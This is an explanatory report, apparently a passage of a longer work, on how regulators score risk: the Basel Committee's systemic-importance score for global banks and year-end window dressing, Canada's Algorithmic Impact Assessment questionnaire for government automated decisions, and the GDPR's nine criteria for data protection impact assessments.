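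Barr has a reasonable answer on timing. The full liquidity ratio would have required SVB to hold more cash or raise steadier funding months before the run, and a shortfall would have been much harder to overlook than a supervisor's letter. SVB's assets also grew by more than 80% during 2021, while the Fed was still moving it to a team that supervises larger banks. Applying stricter rules earlier might have made SVB grow more carefully, but they probably would not have saved it once the run started.

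#### Changes to supervision in 2026

Bowman replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, and American regulators have since moved toward her view. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adopted rules that tell examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). SVB's bonds and deposits were material financial risks, so this focus might have helped. But some of the earlier findings at SVB concerned governance and risk management, and examiners might now give such findings less weight until losses appear.

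The Fed voted six to one in September to change its stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging gives banks steadier requirements, but the test will respond slowly to a bank that is growing as fast as SVB did. If a bank's projected losses double from 2% to 4% of its assets, for example, the average in the first year is only 3%.

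### The Basel Committee's score for global banks

Regulators use scores to decide which of the largest international banks count as systemically important. The Basel Committee, an international forum of bank supervisors, calculates the scores, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities, publishes the resulting list every November. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) traces the list to measures from 2011 that were meant to address both the danger such banks pose and "moral hazard", the temptation to take risks because one expects to be rescued.

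The score has five categories with equal weight, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page:

- size
- cross-border activity
- interconnectedness, or how much a bank lends to and borrows from other financial firms
- substitutability, or how hard it would be to replace services such as payments
- complexity, which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value.

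A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Committee averages the five category scores, and a bank whose average is at least 130 basis points goes on the list.

#### A worked example

We can measure a hypothetical bank against the Committee's published totals for the end of 2024. The bank specialises in custody, which means safeguarding investors' shares and bonds.

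The bank's total exposures are €561 billion. The sample's total is €112,282 billion, so the bank's share is 0.50%, or 50 basis points. Size has only one indicator, so this is also the bank's score for that category.

In the substitutability category, custody and payments each count for a third, and underwriting and trading make up the rest. The bank holds €41 trillion of the sample's €228 trillion in custody, which is 18%, or 1,800 basis points. It makes €310 trillion of the €3,449 trillion in payments, which is 9%, or 900 basis points. It does almost no underwriting or trading, so its score would be (1,800 + 900) ÷ 3 = 900, but the Committee caps this category at 500.

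| Category | The bank's share of the sample total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5% of exposures | 50 |
| Cross-border activity | 0.8% of claims, 1.2% of liabilities | 100 |
| Interconnectedness | 0.6% of assets and 0.9% of liabilities within the financial system, 0.3% of securities issued | 60 |
| Substitutability | 18% of custody, 9% of payments | 900, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 2% of privately traded derivatives, 1% of trading and available-for-sale securities, no hard-to-value assets | 100 |

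The bank's overall score is (50 + 100 + 60 + 500 + 100) ÷ 5 = 162, which puts it on the list.

Banks on the list fall into five "buckets" by score. The lowest covers scores from 130 to 229 basis points and requires extra capital worth 1% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The surcharge rises to 1.5% at 230, 2% at 330, 2.5% at 430 and 3.5% at 530. Our bank is in the lowest bucket, but without the cap it would have scored 242 and landed in the next one. If it has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, the cap lowers its capital requirement by €1 billion.

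#### What the score leaves out

The Committee capped the substitutability score because it thought the category was affecting custody and payment banks more than intended. But the cap creates a hidden conjunctive requirement, as point scores often do. Substitutability can contribute at most 500 ÷ 5 = 100 basis points, which is below the cut-off, so even a bank that made every payment in the sample would need points from another category to qualify. The other four categories have no cap, and a score of 650 in any one of them is enough.

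The score is also relative. The total exposures of the sample grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. If a bank's exposures had stayed at €1 trillion, its size score would have fallen from 151 to 89, although its failure might do as much damage as before. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. A relative score makes sense for ranking banks, but it cannot show whether the whole system has become more dangerous.

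Silicon Valley Bank would have scored far below the Basel Committee's cut-off for global systemic importance. Its $212 billion in assets at the end of 2022 amounted to roughly 20 basis points on size, and it was much less active in most of the other areas the Committee measures. This was not a failure of the global score, because national authorities are responsible for banks that endanger a single country, and the American regulatory tiers were supposed to cover them.

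The authorities can use supervisory judgement to place a bank in a bucket even if its score falls outside that bucket's range, so a bank with an unusual role can still be included. This makes banks less certain how they will be classified. The catch-all clause in the EU's chemicals law creates similar uncertainty.

The list changes slowly. The 2026 edition, published on 25 November, has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up to the third bucket, and Japan's MUFG moved down to the first. Changes in complexity affected scores the most. JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket, and the fifth is empty. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports no change among the Chinese banks. ICBC had moved up a bucket in 2025, however, which raised its surcharge from 1.5% to 2%.

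### Banks that shrink in December

The scores depend heavily on year-end figures, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few weeks, a practice regulators call window dressing.

A slightly lower score can greatly reduce the capital a bank needs. For example, if a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets lowers its score from 235 to 229, its surcharge falls from 1.5% to 1% and it needs €5 billion less capital. Privately traded derivatives make up a third of one category, or a fifteenth of the total score. To lower its score by six basis points through them alone, the bank must reduce its share of the sample total by 90 basis points, or about €6.4 trillion at the end-2024 level. This figure counts the face value of contracts, and a bank can often cancel contracts that offset each other without changing its risk much.

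American banks have had a further reason to care about the score since November 2025, when regulators completed a change to the leverage rule for the country's global banks. Each bank's parent company used to need an extra buffer of 2% of its total exposures. The buffer is now half of its Basel surcharge, or 1.25% for JPMorgan Chase, so dropping a bucket reduces it. Dropping a bucket often leaves the risk-based surcharge itself unchanged, because US regulators also calculate that surcharge by a second method and apply the larger result, which is usually the second.

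Banks appear to respond to the scoring. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), Behn, Mangiante and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at the end of the year. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. The researchers warned that the scores may understate how important these banks are and distort their ranking. A bank that cannot shrink easily may end up in a higher bucket than an equally important bank that can.

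The Basel Committee's own analyses also found window dressing by some banks, according to A-Team Insight, which reports that the Committee was worried about disruption in financial markets too. If several of the world's biggest lenders withdraw from a market in the same week of December, even financially sound firms may struggle to borrow.

In March 2024 the Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year for most indicators. This would remove most of the benefit of lowering a score in December. A bank that scored 235 for eleven months and 229 in December would average 234.5 and stay in its bucket. But banks would have to collect the figures far more often, including some they now calculate only once a year. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals and each bank's indicators alongside the list, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they cannot tell from year-end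 figures what a bank looked like in October. In April 2026 the Committee was still basing its next assessment on data for the end of 2025.

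## Scoring AI systems and data processing

Scores for AI systems depend more on judgement than the Basel Committee's scores for banks, which are based on figures that outsiders can check. Canada's federal government gives its departments a questionnaire with points for each answer, while European data protection authorities have organisations count how many of nine warning signs apply to a use of personal data. In both cases, the organisation that wants to use the system normally answers the questions.

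### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it automates certain decisions. It only has to do so if the system meets all five conditions in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

- A federal department uses the system.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
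- It makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in use on real clients, not just in an experiment.

This scope test is conjunctive, so a system is scored only if it meets every condition. A private company's feed or chatbot fails the first condition, and some government software fails the test too. A chatbot that advises officials on how to handle a case is in scope, but one that directs the public to government websites is not. If the second chatbot sent thousands of people to the wrong benefits page, it could cost them money without ever being scored.

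The narrow scope suits the directive's purpose of making government decisions fair and open to challenge. Within that scope, the directive covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, and it still applies when an official makes the final decision. Privacy and security rules also apply to systems outside the directive's scope.

The current questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes, has 65 questions about risk:

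| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks. A department that gets at least 80% of those points deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Up to 25% is Level 1, 26% to 50% is Level 2, 51% to 75% is Level 3, and anything higher is Level 4.

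Suppose a system has a raw score of 95 (56%), which puts it at Level 3. With 62 points for mitigation, its score falls to about 81 (48%) and it drops to Level 2. With 61 points, it gets no reduction and stays at Level 3.

### A benefits system that scored 30

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the department's answers for a model that sorts requests to recalculate people's unemployment benefits, about 300,000 requests a year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the requests that would leave the benefit unchanged, and officials can concentrate on the others.

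| Questions about | Points |
|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | 2 |
| Type of decision | 1 |
| Degree of automation and effects | 9 |
| Data | 18 |
| Raw impact score | 30 |

The department got 29 points for mitigation, too few to reduce the system's score. The system was rated Level 1 under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which had a maximum score other than 169. Level 1 requires no outside review and allows the system to make decisions without direct human involvement, but the department must publish an explanation of how the system works.

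Most of the points came from data. Using several data sources and connecting to other IT systems added eight points. Five questions about the effects on people's rights, equality, health and finances, and on the environment, added only five points because the department answered "little to no impact" each time. It is odd for data sources and connections to count for more than these effects, although bad data from another system can cause wrong decisions.

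Some of the answers are debatable. The department said its clients were not particularly vulnerable and the stakes were not very high, yet many people who claim unemployment benefits have little money to spare. In the worst case it described, someone is owed a higher benefit but the model marks their claim as unchanged. The department reported that the model identified unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. If that means one in ten of the claims it closes should have changed, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. Officials check some closed claims at random and recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but people who don't know they are underpaid have no reason to ask.

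No question in this assessment covers how many people the system affects. The department could have given the same answers, and got the same 30 points, for a system that handled 300 claims a year. The Secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often if the system affects many clients, but answering the same questions again would still leave out aggregate harm.

Like other scoring triggers, the point system contains a hidden AND, because a system needs points in more than one area to reach the highest levels. Under the current maximums, the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions are worth 52 points, or 31% of the total, which would put a system with no other points at Level 2. A system with the maximum in every area except data would get 67% and could not reach Level 4. Real systems nearly always get a few points in several areas, but these limits show how much a mild score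 in one area can dilute a severe score in another.

Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A team that has studied its system's effects on disabled people may therefore score higher than one that hasn't.

### Two of nine criteria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to assess the impact of any use of personal data that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), often called WP248, set out nine criteria for identifying such uses. The Working Party was a group of national data protection authorities, since replaced by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). A use of data that meets two of the criteria will need an assessment in most cases, and sometimes one is enough.

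The table applies the criteria to the billion-user feed from earlier sections and to a popular companion chatbot that remembers its users' conversations.

| Criterion | Social media feed | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates, scores or profiles people | Yes | Probably, if it infers moods or interests |
| Makes automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Doubtful | Doubtful |
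| Systematically monitors people | Yes | Arguably |
| Uses sensitive or highly personal data | Probably | Yes |
| Processes data on a large scale | Yes | Yes |
| Combines datasets in ways people would not expect | Depends on the company | Probably not |
| Involves vulnerable people, such as children or patients | Yes, if children use it | Yes, if children or mentally ill people use it |
| Uses new technology or applies technology in a new way | Doubtful | Yes |
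| Prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract | No | No |

Both products need an assessment, and their companies would struggle to argue otherwise. The feed clearly meets three criteria, so its company would have to deny two of them to avoid an assessment, for example by claiming that it neither profiles its users nor monitors what they do. The chatbot would probably need an assessment even with only 5,000 users, because people tell it intimate things and the technology is new. Neither result depends on whether the product is used in a sensitive sector or on what the company intends it to do.

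The playlist generator would probably need an assessment too. It profiles two million listeners, which meets the criteria on profiling and scale, although it harms nobody. A rule that requires two criteria out of nine is much closer to OR than to AND. If each criterion applied independently to 10% of harmless uses of data, about 23% of those uses would meet at least two. Requiring three would cut this to 5%, but would miss more harmful uses. The Working Party could accept many false alarms because the duty is only to assess the risks, which is much less burdensome than the full set of duties on high-risk AI.

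Counting criteria also ignores differences in degree, so a feed with a billion users gets the same single mark for scale as a playlist generator with two million. Some of the criteria overlap, so one practice can count several times. A bank that uses credit scores to refuse loans may meet the criteria on scoring, automated decisions and denial of a service. The Working Party allows for exceptions. A single doctor's patient records meet two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the guidelines list them as unlikely to need an assessment. An organisation that meets the criteria but decides its risk is low must document its reasons and its data protection officer's views.

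The criteria also concern what a company does with data, which is only loosely related to whether its product harms people. A companion chatbot that ran on the user's phone and sent no data to the company might not trigger the GDPR duty, but a lonely user could become just as dependent on it.

#### Why the EDPS wanted this approach for AI

In 2020 the EDPS found the Commission's test of sector and use too narrow and wanted the level of risk to reflect the Working Party's criteria instead. The EDPS listed ten criteria because it included data transfers outside the EU, which are not among the Working Party's final nine.

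One of its reasons was the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a grave risk before they can tell how likely it is. The nine criteria fit this principle well because a company knows before release whether its product will profile people or handle intimate data, but may take years to find out whether the product harms them. The EDPS also wanted an impact assessment before any use of AI, whether or not it involved personal data. The AI Act instead relies mainly on a list of uses.

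The criteria were still in use in 2026. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), which the Board adopted for public consultation in March, refers organisations to the 2017 guidelines for the reasons to carry out an assessment. The template is a form for recording the results, so it does not change who needs an assessment. It also cannot show whether legislators will amend the duty to carry one out.

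An organisation using the template must describe the risks from accidents and attacks, and also those that remain "even if everything works exactly as designed", which many tests of AI risk leave out. An example would be a feed that keeps children awake because it predicts their interests so well.

### The feed and the chatbot under Canada's score

If we ignore the scope test, we can also put both products through the Canadian questionnaire. Suppose the company and a critic each fill it in. The scores below are rough estimates based on the maximum for each area, not the exact points for each answer. They assume too little mitigation to qualify for a score reduction.

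| Area (maximum) | Feed, company's answers | Feed, critic's answers | Chatbot, company's answers | Chatbot, critic's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project (22) | 4 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| System (17) | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Algorithm (15) | 10 | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Type of decision (8) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact (52) | 10 | 36 | 10 | 38 |
| Data (55) | 35 | 42 | 14 | 28 |
| Total (169) | 64 | 114 | 42 | 102 |
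| Percentage and level | 38%, Level 2 | 67%, Level 3 | 25%, Level 1 | 60%, Level 3 |

Based on the company's answers, the feed scores one level higher than the chatbot almost entirely because it uses more data from more sources. These differences in data have little to do with whether either product makes people hostile, dependent or suicidal.

About half of the gap between the company and the critic comes from the impact questions, and both could be answering honestly. The employment department's form had respondents say what the effects on individuals' health and well-being "will likely be". If a feed seriously harms one user in 100,000, the likely effect on any individual is close to nothing, so the company can reasonably choose the lowest answer. The critic chooses a high one because 10,000 people are harmed among a billion users. The wording favours the company because it covers the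 effect on a typical person rather than the total harm.

Even if the company accepted the critic's view of the chatbot's impact, its mild answers to the other questions would keep the total at 70 points, or 41%. The chatbot would be at Level 2, the same level the feed gets when the company answers every question. To use such a questionnaire for consumer products, a legislator could add a question about reach and let a very severe answer on impact raise the level by itself.

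Answers to the European criteria depend less on who gives them, since most of the criteria concern facts about the product that an outsider could check. But the criteria determine only whether a company must carry out an assessment. The company then has to judge how serious the harm is, which leads to the same disagreement.

### Who checks the answers

To guard against generous self-scoring, Canada requires departments to have at least one qualified expert review a system at Level 2 or above, and at least two at Level 4. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers start by checking the department's answers and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies that require a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. The department must publish the review or a summary before putting the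 system into use.

The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide recommends experts from outside the department and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. A bigger weakness is that Level 1 systems need no review, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to reach Level 1 avoids the check most likely to reveal the mistake. In the example above, an expert would review the company's answers about the feed but not its answers about the chatbot, where the company and the critic disagree most. Reviewing a random sample of Level 1 assessments would cheaply show how often this happens.

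Departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one had been published, by the Treasury Board itself. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had all used the process by 2024. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Treasury Board team overseeing the process calls it a work in progress. The team has changed how it calculates scores, so results from different years may not be comparable.

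IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, shows that the immigration department had published seven assessments by December 2023. The first two on its list, for systems that help process applications from spouses and visitors, were both at Level 2. Another IRCC document (2023) gives a raw score of 52 and 35 points for mitigation, also at Level 2, but states that the department may keep the system's rules secret to protect the immigration system. If it does, the public can see the score but cannot check what produced it.

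*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 AI systems across 42 federal institutions in a government register from November 2025. Departments use 86% of these systems internally, to work more efficiently. Many of the 409 may be outside the directive's scope and so would not need an assessment. But the register is a poor tool for finding out which systems should have had one, since Das and colleagues found that it systematically obscures how much discretion officials have and how they deal with uncertainty.

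Outsiders can see even less under the European rule, because the GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments. Users and researchers often cannot tell whether one exists. The EDPS recommended in 2020 that organisations publish at least the main findings where possible. An organisation that skips a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the EDPS also pointed out that most data protection authorities considered their staff, money and technical resources insufficient, which makes regulators less likely to ask for a missing assessment.
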